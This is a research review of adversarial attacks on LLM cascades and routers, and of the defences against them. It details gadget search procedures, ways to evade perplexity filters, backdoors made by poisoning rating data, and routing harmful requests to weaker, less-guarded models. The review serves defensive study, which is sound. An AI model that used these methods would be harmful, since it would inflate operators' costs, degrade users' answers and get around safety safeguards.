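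*Economic Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) found a similar case on difficult maths questions, where one cascade offered a better trade-off between accuracy, cost and speed than its large model alone in most scenarios, even when each mistake was assumed to cost up to $10,000. At that price, one extra mistake in the 250 test questions would add $40 to the average cost of a question, so the cascade is very unlikely to have made more mistakes than the large model. The small model was unusually good at checking its own answers, but it also graded the results, which may have made it look better than it was.

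The paper also gives a formula that separates the effect of the deferral decisions from that of the deferral rate. If d is the deferral rate, e_w and e_s are the two models' error rates, and D is 1 when the cascade defers and 0 otherwise, then

cascade error = (1 − d) × e_w + d × e_s + Cov(D, strong wrong) − Cov(D, weak wrong)

The first two terms give the error of a cascade that defers at random. The covariances measure how much deferral varies with each model's errors, so a good judge makes the last covariance large.

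On the gold headlines, the attack made the judge's choices slightly worse than random deferral. On clean data, deferring 55% of queries at random would give 63% accuracy, and the judge raised that to 78%. Under attack at p = 0, deferring 21% at random would give about 26%, but the cascade reached only 23% with the judge. A perfect judge would have deferred every query that the weak model got wrong, keeping the cascade's accuracy at 63% or higher despite the suffix.

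### Attacks on cascades the attacker cannot inspect

The results so far assume full access to the weak model and the judge. Sun and colleagues also used suffixes from one cascade, without changes, on others that call commercial models through an API. The following results come from suffixes built on the cascade of GPT-2, a BERT judge and Phi-3-medium:

| Weak and strong model | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Change in API cost |
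|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o | 93.5% | 76.0% | −15% |
| Grok-3-mini, Claude Opus 4.5 | 94.0% | 74.5% | −45% |
| Claude 3 Haiku, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 91.0% | 75.5% | −26% |

Accuracy fell by 15 to 20 points, a large drop for suffixes built on much older and smaller models. The suffixes were not built on the commercial models, but the judges were still small open models, in one case another BERT. The starting scores match those on the gold headlines, so these tests probably cover only that task.

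In the tables, cost fell in every case, although the text describes the attack on API cascades as "increasing the computational cost". A lower cost is expected because all these suffixes were made at p = 0, where the cascade keeps more answers from the cheap model. In cascades of three API models, accuracy fell by roughly 16 to 23 points and cost by 10 to 45%.

The appendix gives no example of transfer at p = 1, to either open or commercial models. The tests therefore show that the attack on accuracy transfers, but not that the attack on cost does.

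In four transfers between open models, cost rose by 2 to 59%. The largest increase came when ALBERT, another small language model, replaced BERT as the judge. Under attack, ALBERT's decisions were right 67% of the time, compared with 18% for BERT. The suffix made the weak model fail, and ALBERT sent many of the failures to the strong model. The operator therefore pays more but gets some of the errors corrected, unless the part of the suffix aimed at the judge also transfers, in which case cost falls and the errors remain.

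Sun and colleagues also tested a cost attack that needs only limited access to the system. They replaced the gradient search with a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly varies and selects suffixes using only the system's responses. The attack remained effective over a range of p values, though somewhat less so. The attacker still has to query the individual models or see some of the routing decisions, which a commercial service may not allow.

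Adding a random suffix requires no access. It raised token cost by 8 to 110% in every cascade and task for which the paper reports results, and it also reduced accuracy. The paper did not test random suffixes on the API cascades, so it is unclear whether a few meaningless words would affect commercial models and their judges as strongly.

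## Attacks on routers that choose a model before any answer exists

A router decides from the query alone, so an attacker only has to make the query look hard. At the earlier prices, each upgraded query costs the operator 9 more with a router and 10 more with a cascade, because the router doesn't run the weak model first. All the experiments in this section used text.

### Ten tokens that make a query look hard

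The best-known attack comes from Shafran, Schuster and colleagues (2025), in *Rerouting LLM Routers*. The routers they studied compute a score S(x) for a query x and send it to the strong model if S(x) reaches a threshold τ. The attack puts a short string c in front of the query, so that the router scores c ‖ x instead. Shafran and colleagues call the string a confounder gadget and find it by trial and error:

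1. Start with ten exclamation marks.
2. Pick one of the ten positions at random and try 32 random tokens there.
3. Keep the version with the highest score S(c), computed with no query attached.
4. Repeat up to 100 times, but stop after 25 rounds without improvement.

The resulting gadgets are gibberish, and one begins "legationbelongs967reglo". The search needs the router's scores but not its gradients, and it tries at most 3,200 replacements. On one GPU, it took about half an hour on average for the slowest router. Sun and colleagues' suffixes for text cascades can need a much longer search for each query, whereas a gadget, like the border trigger, works on queries the attacker has not yet written.

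The attack works even though the string c is scored on its own, without a question. Putting c in front of a real question x often pulled the score below S(c), but S(c) starts so high that S(c ‖ x) still tends to exceed S(x), usually by enough to cross the threshold.

### Results on open-source routers

Shafran and colleagues tested the gadgets on four routers from RouteLLM, an open-source project. All four rely on ratings that compare different models' answers to the same queries:

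- The similarity router looks up which model did better on similar past queries. It has no parameters trained in advance.
- The matrix factorisation router combines learned vectors for the query and for each model to predict which model will do better.
- The BERT router is a small text classifier.
- The Llama router is an 8-billion-parameter language model fine-tuned to give scores from 1 to 5.

They set each threshold to send about half of clean queries to the strong model. With full access to the router, the gadgets achieved these upgrade rates, averaged over ten gadgets per router:

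| Benchmark | Similarity | Matrix factorisation | BERT | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench (open-ended questions) | 100% | 100% | 100% | 73% |
| MMLU (multiple choice) | 90% | 78% | 100% | 95% |
| GSM8K (school maths) | 98% | 100% | 100% | 94% |

Adding the gadget did not move any query from the strong model to the weak one, so an attacker can add it to every query without first guessing which model the router would choose.

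An attacker who doesn't know the router can build the gadget on a different one. With gadgets built this way, the average upgrade rate fell to 70%, with 57% on MMLU and 73% on GSM8K. Longer gadgets transferred better, raising the average to 81% with 20 tokens and 84% with 50. With five tokens, the search made no progress.

Adding ten random tokens, without any search, upgraded between 6% and 97% of queries, depending on the router and benchmark. Random suffixes also raised costs in Sun and colleagues' cascades. Part of the weakness is therefore that these systems tend to treat odd text as difficult, but an attacker who wants reliable results still needs the search.

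The gadget leaves the question intact, and the extra text mostly has little effect on the strong model's answer. Some replies mentioned a jumble of characters but still answered the question. With GPT-4 as the strong model, accuracy on GSM8K rose from 62–68% to 85–90%. In a pairing where the two models had similar accuracy on MMLU (66% and 64%), MMLU accuracy barely changed for most routers. As with the forced deferral attack, the user benefits only where the strong model is clearly better.

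### Commercial routers in late 2024

Shafran and colleagues also tried the 40 gadgets, unchanged, on commercial services that choose a model for each query. They used the 72 questions from MT-Bench, with GPT-4o as the expensive model in the main comparisons:

| Service | Clean queries sent to GPT-4o | Upgrade rate | Total cost, clean and attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unify | 49% | 79 to 91% | $0.13, $0.21 to $0.23 |
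| NotDiamond | 82% | 15 to 21% | not measured |
| OpenRouter | 4% | 0 or 100%, depending on the gadget | $0.03, $0.25 if the gadget worked |

On Unify, the attack raised the cost by a factor of about 1.7. It was much less effective on NotDiamond, where the upgrade rate overstates its effect. Only 18% of the 72 queries were going to the cheap model, so upgrading a fifth of those moved fewer than three queries. Another 1 to 3% of the others dropped to the cheap model. If that percentage refers to queries originally bound for GPT-4o, the share reaching GPT-4o rose by three points at most.

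Nine of the 40 gadgets raised OpenRouter's cost more than eightfold, and the other 31 had no effect. An attacker who picked a gadget at random would have raised the expected cost by a factor of about 2.6, while one who could tell which model had answered would have kept a gadget that worked. Shafran and colleagues couldn't explain the all-or-nothing pattern because OpenRouter did not document how its router chooses a model.

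The services were tested two years ago with models that have since been superseded, so these results don't show how the same services would respond now. Later studies by other groups returned to the open-source routers instead of repeating the commercial tests.

Routing is now more widely used. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) note in *RerouteGuard* that OpenAI built a real-time router into GPT-5, which by one estimate saves $1.86 billion a year. They also cite a news report of an attack in which a user writes "Respond quickly" before a harmful request to get the router to choose a cheaper model with weaker safeguards.

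### Telling the router what to do

An attacker might not need gibberish if two ordinary words can redirect a query. Shafran and colleagues tested four instructions that told the router to treat the query as complex. They wrote two themselves and had Gemini and GPT-4o write one each.

The instructions mostly failed, and many backfired. None of them upgraded any query on the matrix factorisation router, and on GSM8K they all made it send the weak model every query it would otherwise have sent to the strong one. The similarity router upgraded every MT-Bench query but at most 6% of those from GSM8K. The exception was Gemini's instruction, which upgraded 98 to 100% of queries on the BERT router on all three benchmarks.

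These routers turn text into a score and don't follow instructions in it. They score the words "treat this as complex" like any other text, and those words may resemble past queries that the weak model handled well. Whether such an instruction helps the attacker therefore depends largely on luck.

In a multimodal cascade, the weak model reads the instruction and can act on it. Liu and colleagues used a baseline instruction that asks the model to challenge its first choice, and it raised the reroute rate moderately. A model that follows this instruction may become less sure of its answer, which lowers the confidence score. The instruction also asks for a comparison before the answer, while the rest of the prompt demands the option letter on the first line, and that conflict could lower the score by itself. The two studies show that an instruction can affect the decision more directly in a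 cascade than in a router that chooses a model in advance. However, they used different instructions and measures, so they don't establish that instructions reroute queries to the strong model more easily in cascades.

### Ordinary wording and poisoned ratings

An attacker can still fool a router with ordinary wording by copying the style of hard queries instead of giving orders. In *Life-Cycle Routing Vulnerabilities of LLM Router*, Lin, Ji and colleagues (2025) collected queries that several routers sent to the strong model with high confidence. The queries tended to be long and to contain words such as "instruction" and "definition". The researchers then used GPT-4o to extract generic openings from them, such as requests to analyse a sentence's structure or transform a text step by step, and put these openings before simple questions.

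With such an opening, the Llama router sent 69% of simple questions to the strong model, the matrix factorisation router 37% and the similarity router 30%. A trigger built from the Llama router's gradients reached 76.5%. These figures include any simple questions that the router would have sent to the strong model without the trigger, so they are not upgrade rates. The attack still had an effect, because the predicted probability that the strong model would do better rose by 15 to 40 percentage points with the generic openings and by 53 with the gradient-based trigger.

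Lin and colleagues also attacked routers before deployment. Routers of this kind learn from public rating platforms such as Chatbot Arena, where anyone can compare two models' answers. An attacker could rate answers to simple questions that begin with a fixed phrase, always favouring the strong model. A router trained on those ratings would associate the phrase with the strong model but otherwise behave normally.

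One simulated attack used a three-word nonsense phrase to poison the 10% of queries with the lowest predicted win rate for the strong model. The phrase then sent 98% of test queries to the strong model on the Llama router and 86% on the matrix factorisation router. Routing accuracy on clean queries fell by 4.8% and 0.2% respectively, so the backdoor in the matrix factorisation router would be very hard to notice. Poisoning randomly chosen queries was somewhat less effective, sending 92% and 78% of test queries to the strong model.

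The three-word phrase had no effect on the similarity router, and a 25-token phrase worked on only 1.3% of queries. The router has no parameters to train, so it never learns to link the phrase to the strong model, and a few extra words barely change which past queries count as similar.

Lin and colleagues consider this kind of poisoning relatively easy, but 10% is a lot of data. Their dataset has 38,547 questions, according to Zhang and colleagues, so an attacker might have to plant nearly 4,000 ratings. The simulation doesn't test whether a rating platform would notice them.

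### One comparison of four routers

Zhang and colleagues ran the methods of both earlier groups on the same four routers, with GPT-4o as the strong model and Mixtral 8x7B as the weak one. They group the threats by what the attacker wants:

- Cost escalation sends simple queries to the strong model.
- Quality hijacking sends hard queries to the weak model, so that the answers get worse.
- Safety bypass sends harmful requests to the weak model because it refuses less often.

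For the first two, they assume an attacker who intercepts other people's queries and adds the trigger. In Liu and colleagues' attack, the attacker instead alters their own image to get a better answer.

The table shows the share of GSM8K queries that each attack moved in the intended direction. "Searched tokens" are gadgets like those Shafran and colleagues use, and "generic wording" is Lin and colleagues' approach.

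| Router | To strong, searched tokens | To strong, generic wording | To weak, searched tokens | To weak, generic wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 99% | 90% | 74% | 39% |
| Matrix factorisation | 99% | 63% | 95% | 77% |
| Similarity | 90% | 79% | 71% | 18% |
| Llama | 86% | 41% | 10% | 30% |

GPT-4o extracted the generic wording from hard queries, which Zhang and colleagues found using the same four routers they then attacked. They describe the wording as an attack that needs no knowledge of the router, but an attacker facing an unknown router would probably do worse.

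Pushing queries to the strong model was easier than pushing them to the weak one. Zhang and colleagues suggest that rare words make any query look more complex, which works against an attacker who wants the weak model. On the Llama router, tokens chosen to send MMLU queries to the weak model instead cut that model's share from 50% to 32.5%. Shafran and colleagues had seen the same reversal on that router.

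The router's internal representations fit this explanation. In the last layer of the Llama router, simple queries with a trigger lay close to genuinely complex queries and far from other simple ones. They also formed their own tight cluster, the pattern that Zhang and colleagues' detector is meant to detect.

Accuracy followed the routing closely because the two models differed so much at maths. GPT-4o alone got 58% of these problems right and Mixtral 14%. With half the queries going to each model, the system got 33 to 38% right, depending on the router. Tokens found by search to steer queries to the strong model raised this to between 55 and 58%. Tokens that steered queries to the weak model cut accuracy from 38% to 15% on the matrix factorisation router. This drop is a failure of answer integrity, comparable to a cascade that keeps wrong answers, but the attacker only has to send the weak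 model problems it can't solve, rather than cause it to err.

In the safety tests, GPT-4o gave harmful answers to 10% of the 250 harmful prompts and Mixtral to 76%. Against the matrix factorisation router, adding tokens found by search moved 92% of the prompts that would have gone to GPT-4o to Mixtral instead, and the overall share of harmful answers rose from 43% to 73%. On the other routers, no attack moved more than 45% of such prompts.

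An attacker may not need a trigger to get a harmful request to the weak model. *How Robust Are Router-LLMs?* (2025) found that routers sent most of the harmful requests in its test there anyway. The weak model, Mistral-7B, complied with all of them, while GPT-4o refused every request that came without a persuasive disguise. A harmful request can be short and simple, so a router that looks only at difficulty may not send it to the better-guarded model.

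### Why the similarity router looks both strong and weak

Lin and colleagues conclude that routers without trained parameters are the most robust. Their evidence is good for poisoned ratings, but the other two studies contradict them for triggers added to a query. Shafran and colleagues' attack reached upgrade rates of 90 to 100% on the similarity router, and Zhang and colleagues measured a rate of about 90% on GSM8K.

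The likely reason is that this router's scores are tightly bunched. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, adding tokens found by search raised its predicted win rate for the strong model by only 1.6 percentage points on average, yet 90% of the GSM8K queries bound for the weak model crossed the threshold. The median score was between 0.220 and 0.229 on all four sets of queries, although these ranged from school maths to harmful requests. When the threshold is in the middle of such a narrow band, most queries score very close to it.

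Lin and colleagues measured a much larger average rise of 15 points on their similarity router, but only 30% of simple questions reached the strong model. Their threshold presumably lay further from most of the scores. A router's resistance therefore depends on the spread of its scores and the position of its threshold as well as on its design. To compare routers, an operator would have to attack each one at the setting it will use.

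### Routers that read images

None of these attacks targets a router that reads images. Lin and colleagues mention multimodal routing systems but tested only text routers. Liu and colleagues cite two earlier attacks on model choice, Shafran's and Lin's, and both are on text. Any account of how an attack on an image-reading router would work has to start from the routers' designs.

The INAR-VL router described earlier relies on simple image and text features, which a user could change with a photo editor or a few extra sentences. But it uses the cloud only if it predicts clearly better results there than on the device. Blurring the image might lower both predictions and leave the query on the device. If blurring did send the query to the cloud, the cloud model would also have a worse image to work with. Adding text looks more promising because it doesn't change the image.

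Pro-Router's first stage may be easier to fool because it estimates difficulty from surface features of the prompt and can send a query straight to the large model. A long, technical preamble or a few irrelevant pictures might be enough. If that fails, the query goes to a small model first, and the attacker then has to lower that model's confidence score. A hybrid system therefore gives an attacker two chances to reach the expensive model, and protecting only the confidence score leaves the first stage exposed.

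## What filtering, preprocessing and detection achieve

An operator can try to break a trigger before it changes the routing decision, or try to recognise it. Preprocessing alters every input, including legitimate ones. Filters and detectors act only on inputs they flag as suspicious, but these include some legitimate queries. Either kind of defence may stop existing triggers and still fail against an adaptive attacker, who knows about the defence and builds triggers to get past it. Liu and colleagues tested three kinds of preprocessing on a multimodal cascade. The other results in this section come from image classifiers, object detectors, text cascades and text routers.

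### Compression, noise and fewer colours

Liu and colleagues applied each of the following to framed images before the weak model processed them:

- JPEG compression at quality 75
- random noise with a standard deviation of 4% of the brightness range, or about 10 of 255 levels
- a reduction in colour depth from 8 bits to 5, which leaves 32 levels per colour channel instead of 256

The preprocessing tests used the Qwen cascade with answer probability as the score. Reducing the colours had little effect on the attack. Adding noise weakened it only at low calibrated deferral rates, where the threshold is lowest and a score has to fall furthest to cause a deferral. JPEG compression helped most but did not restore the cascade's normal routing.

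JPEG compression divides an image into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels, describes each block as a weighted sum of fixed wave patterns, and rounds each weight to the nearest multiple of some step. *Feature Distillation* (2018), which proposed an extra pass of this rounding as a defence, points out that each weight in an altered image is the original's weight plus the alteration's. Suppose the step is 20 and the original weight is 40. An alteration that adds 6 gives 46, which rounds back to 40, so the alteration disappears. One that adds 60 gives 100, which is already a multiple of 20, so the alteration survives intact. The frame's pixels can take any value, so much of its pattern is probably strong enough to survive. A lower JPEG quality means larger steps, which would remove more of the frame's pattern but also more fine detail, such as small print in a chart.

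The comparison covers only framed images, so it doesn't show how the preprocessing affects honest users' queries. If compression lowers the scores of those queries as well, the cascade will defer more queries even when nobody attacks it. Lowering the ten example scores from the first section by 0.05 would push a fourth query below the threshold of 0.60 and raise the reroute rate from 30% to 40%. An operator who compresses every image should therefore recalibrate the threshold on compressed images. Liu and colleagues also didn't test frames trained to survive the preprocessing.

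### Attackers who train through the preprocessing

Preprocessing looked more promising against early-exit networks. Gu and colleagues' survey of latency attacks describes DefQ, a defence that chooses JPEG rounding steps based on the frequencies DeepSloth disturbs. DefQ restored early-exit rates to at least 85% on three networks. Its designers conjectured that defences of this type would also withstand adaptive attackers.

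The GateDrain study casts doubt on preprocessing as a defence. Gu and colleagues tested twelve preprocessing defences, including JPEG compression, noise, reduced colour depth, median filtering and random resizing, on their cascade of image classifiers. Once they adapted the attack to the preprocessing, it again sent at least 99.8% of images to the strong model against every defence.

Two standard techniques make this possible. Rounding normally blocks the attacker's calculations because a tiny change to a pixel usually leaves the rounded value the same, so the attacker can't tell which direction to move in. To get around this, the attacker keeps the rounding when running the model but replaces it with a smooth approximation when calculating how to change the pixels. Against random preprocessing, the attacker averages over many random draws and looks for a change that works on most of them.

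An attacker could use both techniques to train a frame. Training already runs the weak model on thousands of framed images, and compressing each image first would add little compute. GateDrain's main attack has an easier task because it computes a separate alteration for each image, while one frame has to work on all of them. But GateDrain can change each pixel by at most 8 brightness levels, a limit that doesn't apply to the frame. Nobody appears to have tested a frame trained this way.

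Purification, a stronger kind of preprocessing, uses an image-generating model to redraw the input without the attacker's pattern. The survey by Gu and colleagues reports a test of one purifier, PDM-Pure, against attacks that slow an object detector's pipeline by adding false detections. Four such attacks made a detector report between 152 and 300 objects per image, and purification brought the number back to the normal 5. JPEG compression did nearly as well on that detector but was less reliable on others. Neither test included an adaptive attacker. Running a generative model on every image would also use some of the compute that a cascade is meant to save.

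### Cropping or masking the frame

Liu and colleagues did not test cropping, the obvious response to a trigger around the edge of an image. It should work very well against their default frame, which surrounds a shrunken copy of the whole picture. Cutting 16 pixels from each side removes the entire trigger and none of the picture.

The same crop removes about 14% of the area of an honest user's image. In the bar chart example, it could cut off the years along the bottom, making the question unanswerable. Covering the border in black or grey hides the same content and may also disturb the model. In Żołna and colleagues' tests, a plain black frame lowered an image classifier's accuracy by four points.

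A fixed crop is also easy to get around. An attacker can use a 32-pixel frame, half of which remains after the crop, or put a plain margin outside the frame so that the crop removes only the margin. Cropping would also leave 86% of the area of the whole-image noise that worked fairly well against answer probability, and it wouldn't touch a patch near the centre. But a wider border shrinks the picture, a patch may hide something the strong model needs, and the noise barely helped against the agreement score, so cropping could make the attack less rewarding even if it doesn't stop it.

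The operator of a cascade could limit the harm to honest users by cropping only images that are about to go to the strong model. The weak model would answer again from the cropped image, and the cascade would keep the new answer if its score reached the threshold. Otherwise the strong model would get the original image. If cropping removed the labels from an honest user's chart, the new answer would probably score low again, and the strong model would get the chart with its labels.

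At the earlier prices of 1 and 10, with 30% of honest queries deferred, the second runs would raise the average cost of an honest query from 4 to at most 4.3. A framed query that the check caught would cost 2 instead of 11. The published experiments don't show how often the check would catch a frame, or how often it would stop an honest query from reaching the strong model it needed.

### Looking for the trigger or its effects

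A defence can also search the image for a trigger. Gu and colleagues' survey lists methods that find adversarial patches from their frequency content or from inconsistencies between video frames, as well as a purifier for vision-language models. These defences mainly target attacks that change a model's answer. Gu and colleagues class them as candidates for use against latency attacks, where their effect is largely untested.

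A border of optimised pixels is conspicuous, so a detector trained on such borders would probably recognise the published ones. An attacker could respond by changing the training objective to penalise borders that look unusual. Legitimate images such as slides, scanned pages and screenshots also have borders, and a detector that flagged them all would be of little use.

The weak model's reply may be more revealing. On framed MMMU images, Gemma's average answer probability was 0.04, far lower than uncertainty between the options alone would produce. An operator could treat such a low score as a warning instead of an ordinary reason to defer, with almost no extra computation. Some legitimate questions would also trigger the warning, for instance when the model starts its reply with a word instead of a letter.

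To avoid the warning, an attacker would need a milder frame that lowers scores only into the range of ordinary hard questions. That is difficult without knowing the threshold, because a drop that is too small won't cause a deferral.

### Noise and filters on text cascades

Sun and colleagues tested four defences against their suffix attack. The first, randomised smoothing, adds random noise to the suffix's embeddings, the vectors that represent its tokens inside the model. On the gold headlines, smoothing raised accuracy from 23% to 29% when the attack tried to keep wrong answers (p = 0), compared with 78% for the clean cascade. When the attack tried to defer everything (p = 1), smoothing slightly raised token cost, from 22.5 to 22.9. In one test on legal sentences, it cut accuracy from 57% to 45.5%. The tests favoured the defence, because a real operator doesn't know where the suffix begins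 and would have to add noise to the rest of the query too.

The other three defences are filters that look for unnatural text and trim it:

- The perplexity filter removes endings that are very improbable under a language model.
- The pattern filter removes text that matches handwritten rules for abnormal strings.
- The characters-per-token filter relies on the fact that gibberish tends to break into short tokens, so it acts when the average token has too few characters.

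All three filters gave partial protection. At p = 1, the attack raised the average token cost on the gold headlines from 13.4 to 22.5. The pattern filter reduced it to 17.4, the perplexity filter to 18.5 and the characters-per-token filter to 20.4. At p = 0, the filters raised accuracy from 23% to between 41.5% and 50%, still far below the clean accuracy of 78%.

Sun and colleagues also varied the strength of each filter. The ranges cover attacks with different values of p:

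| Filter | Attacks stopped, weakest setting | Clean inputs wrongly altered | Attacks stopped, strongest setting | Clean inputs wrongly altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 14–17% | 6.6% | 59–63% | 24.8% |
| Pattern | 4–16% | 2.0% | 22–27% | 6.5% |
| Characters per token | 31–34% | 14.7% | 77–81% | 45.5% |

The characters-per-token filter stopped the most attacks, but the setting that did so also altered nearly half of the clean headlines. Financial headlines contain many prices and abbreviations, which also break into short tokens, so the filter might do less harm on ordinary prose. Stronger settings also trim more tokens, apparently up to 12, which is a lot for a seven-word headline such as "Gold falls on low demand, global cues".

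The two sets of results are hard to reconcile, because the pattern filter recovered the most accuracy and reduced cost the most but stopped the fewest attacks at its strongest setting. None of the tests included an attacker who knew about the filter.

### A perplexity filter against an attacker who adapts

Shafran and colleagues tested a perplexity filter against such an attacker. Their original router gadgets are gibberish and easy to spot. The filter measures the perplexity of each query with GPT-2, which takes little compute. With a threshold of 55, it caught 97% of maths questions carrying a gadget built for the similarity router and wrongly flagged 3% of those without a gadget.

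The attacker then changed the search to look for gadgets that maximise

S(c ‖ x) − α × |PPL(c) − ρ|

where S is the router's score, c the gadget, x the query and PPL the perplexity. The target ρ is the average perplexity of 100 ordinary maths questions, and α, set to 0.01, determines how much naturalness counts. The formula aims for a typical perplexity instead of the lowest possible one because text that is too predictable also stands out. At the same threshold of 55, the filter caught none of the queries with the new gadget.

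That result comes from a single gadget. The AUROC here is the probability that an altered query has a higher perplexity than an unaltered one. Across ten gadgets per router, it averaged 0.66 to 0.71 on maths questions and 0.50 to 0.55, close to chance, on the other two benchmarks. Perplexity therefore gives some signal on maths questions, but any threshold that used it would flag many unaltered queries.

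Even when the filter detected nothing, having to avoid it weakened the attack in some settings. The upgrade rate fell from 98% to 70% for maths questions on the similarity router, and from 100% to 66% for multiple-choice questions on the BERT router. In other cases the rate barely changed.

An attacker who uses ordinary wording doesn't need to adapt to get past a perplexity filter. Zhang and colleagues set the filter's threshold just high enough to let through all their legitimate queries, and the filter caught none of the triggers made of generic phrases.

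Shafran and colleagues also discuss asking a language model whether a query looks natural, or having it paraphrase every query to remove odd strings. Both need an extra model call per query, which reduces the savings from routing, and paraphrasing may lower the quality of the answer.

### Comparing a query with normal ones

RerouteGuard, the detector that Zhang and colleagues built, learns to tell altered queries from normal ones by comparing them in pairs. It processes a new query before the router does:

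1. It picks four normal queries from its training data and pairs each with the new query.
2. A small language model turns both texts in a pair into vectors.
3. A classifier uses the two vectors, their differences and their products to judge whether the texts are of the same kind, meaning both normal or both altered.
4. Since the reference query is normal, a verdict of "different" counts as a vote that the new query is altered. Three votes out of four block it.

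Each training pair contains two normal queries, two altered ones, or one of each. In about half of the mixed pairs, the altered query is a version of the normal one, so both have the same topic and the classifier can tell them apart only by the trigger. A second training objective moves the vectors of queries of the same kind closer together and pushes the two kinds apart.

Training on pairs of queries makes a large difference on unfamiliar kinds of question. A classifier that Zhang and colleagues trained on single queries did well on open-ended questions like those in its training data, but it flagged more than 85% of normal multiple-choice and maths questions.

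RerouteGuard detected more than 99% of altered queries. Zhang and colleagues report an average false alarm rate below 2.5% in their introduction and below 4% in their conclusion. RerouteGuard decides in 9 milliseconds, while the routers it protects take between 40 milliseconds and 8 seconds. The alternatives did much worse. One existing detector of malicious prompts flagged nearly every unaltered query, another was no better than guessing, and a majority vote among the four routers stopped almost no attacks.

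False alarms matter most on hard queries, because routers score them much like altered queries and they benefit most from the strong model. RerouteGuard wrongly flagged about 4% of the 11,421 queries that all four routers rated as difficult, or about 450. The triggers in the tests were new to the detector but came from the same three methods as those in its training data, so the results give little evidence of how well it detects new types of trigger.

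Zhang and colleagues tested adaptive attackers. One could see the detector's score for a trigger and used it as a penalty when searching for triggers, but none of the triggers it found got a query past the detector to the strong model. Another could compute gradients through the detector and succeeded on 26 to 32% of queries, compared with 86 to 99% with no defence.

The second result may understate the risk. If the detector's output has the same meaning as in the first attack, the printed formula for the gradient attack gives higher scores to triggers that the detector is more likely to flag. This may be only a misprint, but if the experiment used that formula, a corrected attack could succeed more often. Zhang and colleagues did not adapt the attack that uses generic wording, because it uses no feedback from the system. An attacker could still rewrite such phrases by hand until one got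 past the detector.

RerouteGuard reads only text, so it would miss the forced deferral attack, which leaves the question unchanged. The same method could in principle compare an image with known clean ones, but that would need a new detector and new tests.

### What to do with a flagged query

If attacks are rare, even a good detector flags more honest queries than altered ones. Suppose 100 of 10,000 queries carry a trigger. A detector that catches all 100 and has a 2.5% false positive rate would also flag about 250 honest queries. The characters-per-token filter at its strongest setting would stop about 80 attacks and alter about 4,500 honest queries. The harm to honest users depends on what the operator does with a flagged query.

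Rejecting a flagged input saves the most compute, but it leaves the user with no answer and gives attackers a new way to cause harm. In the product-review example, a stranger could add a known trigger to a review so that the system refuses to process it. The survey by Gu and colleagues describes how attackers can similarly provoke refusals from systems that check whether a prediction is robust and decline to answer if it isn't.

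A system that cleans a flagged query can still answer it. Sun and colleagues' filters do this when they trim a suffix, and cropping an image would work the same way. After a false alarm, an honest user loses only the part that was removed, which may be trivial or may be something important, such as the years on a chart. If the check comes after the weak model's first answer, that model has to run again on the cleaned query. Cleaning fails if part of the trigger remains.

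Besides rejecting flagged queries, Shafran and colleagues mention answering them with the weak model. This removes the incentive for users who want better answers at the operator's expense, and in a cascade the weak model has already produced an answer. But honest users whose hard questions are wrongly flagged get worse answers. On the maths problems that Zhang and colleagues used, the strong model got 58% right and the weak one 14%. If a detector wrongly flagged 4% of such problems, sending those to the weak model would lower accuracy across all the problems by about 1.8 points.

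The weak model's answer to an altered input can also be much worse than its usual one. In the GateDrain experiments, Gu and colleagues found that the weak model's accuracy fell from 73.1% to 28.8% on altered images, and only about a third of its predictions stayed the same. A user who altered their own image is responsible for the poor answer. But if a stranger altered it, the fallback means that an attack on the operator's costs gives the user a poor answer instead. The fallback is also the wrong response to triggers designed to send hard queries to the weak model, because it sends those queries there too.

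## What a guarantee for routing and answers would require

A cascade that routes by the confidence score alone can't stop forced deferrals without also blocking legitimate ones, wherever the operator sets the threshold. Suppose an easy chart with a trigger around it and an unaltered photograph of a barely legible chart both score 0.30. The cascade has to treat them alike. A threshold of 0.60 sends both to the strong model, while 0.25 keeps both on the weak model, so the honest user gets the weak model's guess.

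A more accurate score wouldn't help either, because the frame can make the weak model's answer worse. The best possible rule, derived by Jitkrittum and colleagues, compares the two models' chances of being right. Suppose the weak model has an 85% chance on the clean chart and the strong model has 90%. If a call to the strong model must add more than 10 percentage points to justify its cost, the rule leaves the query with the weak model. With the frame added, the weak model's chance might fall to 30% while the strong model's stays at 90%. The rule then defers to the strong model, which is the right decision for the framed image. The operator never sees the original image, which didn't need the strong model.

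A defence therefore needs a second signal or a score that attackers can't move far. The previous section's detectors and repeat run on a cropped image provide second signals, but an adaptive attacker may get past them. A guarantee is a proof that covers every change within a stated limit, including attacks nobody has tried yet. Researchers call such a proof for a particular input a certificate.

### How far the score can move

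Let c be the score of the original image, γ the threshold, and Δ the largest shift in the score that any permitted change to any image can cause. An attacker cannot change the routing if

|c − γ| > Δ

Take the ten clean scores from the first section, with the threshold at 0.60, and suppose that Δ is 0.12:

- The queries at 0.31 and 0.44 always go to the strong model.
- The queries at 0.78, 0.85, 0.91, 0.95 and 0.98 always stay with the weak model.
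- The queries at 0.52, 0.63 and 0.70 could go either way.

Even if attackers alter all ten images, the reroute rate stays between 20% and 50%, compared with the intended 30%. At the earlier prices of 1 and 10, the average cost is at most 6, compared with 4 at the intended rate. An operator who worries only about cost just needs a limit on how far scores can fall.

The condition also works in reverse, so the operator can apply it while seeing only the image that arrives. If that image's score is more than Δ from the threshold, the original image's score must have been on the same side.

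The published frame lowered Gemma's average answer probability on MMMU by 0.83, much more than 0.12. No score exceeds 1, so if scores can fall by 0.40, no query is guaranteed to stay above a threshold of 0.60.

Randomised smoothing is one way to prove a limit. The system adds random noise to many copies of an image, runs the model on each copy and takes a majority vote. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved how large a change such a vote can withstand. Applied to a choice between keeping and deferring, their result is

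R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

where σ is the standard deviation of the noise and p is the probability that a noisy copy leads to the majority decision. Φ⁻¹ converts this probability into a number of standard deviations. No change shorter than R can reverse the vote. The length of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all pixel values. With brightness on a scale from 0 to 1, σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, R is about 1.16.

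The system has to estimate p from repeated runs, which is expensive in a cascade. At the earlier prices, a cascade that defers 30% of queries saves money only if it runs the weak model fewer than seven times per query. If six runs all lead to "keep", the operator can be 95% confident only that p is at least 0.61. This lower bound reduces R to 0.14.

*Certifying Confidence via Randomized Smoothing* (2020) applies the idea to the score itself. It gives a lower bound on the score, averaged over random noise, when the input changes by a limited amount. The routing condition needs this kind of bound. Adding noise did little against the suffix attack on text cascades, but that test involved no certificate.

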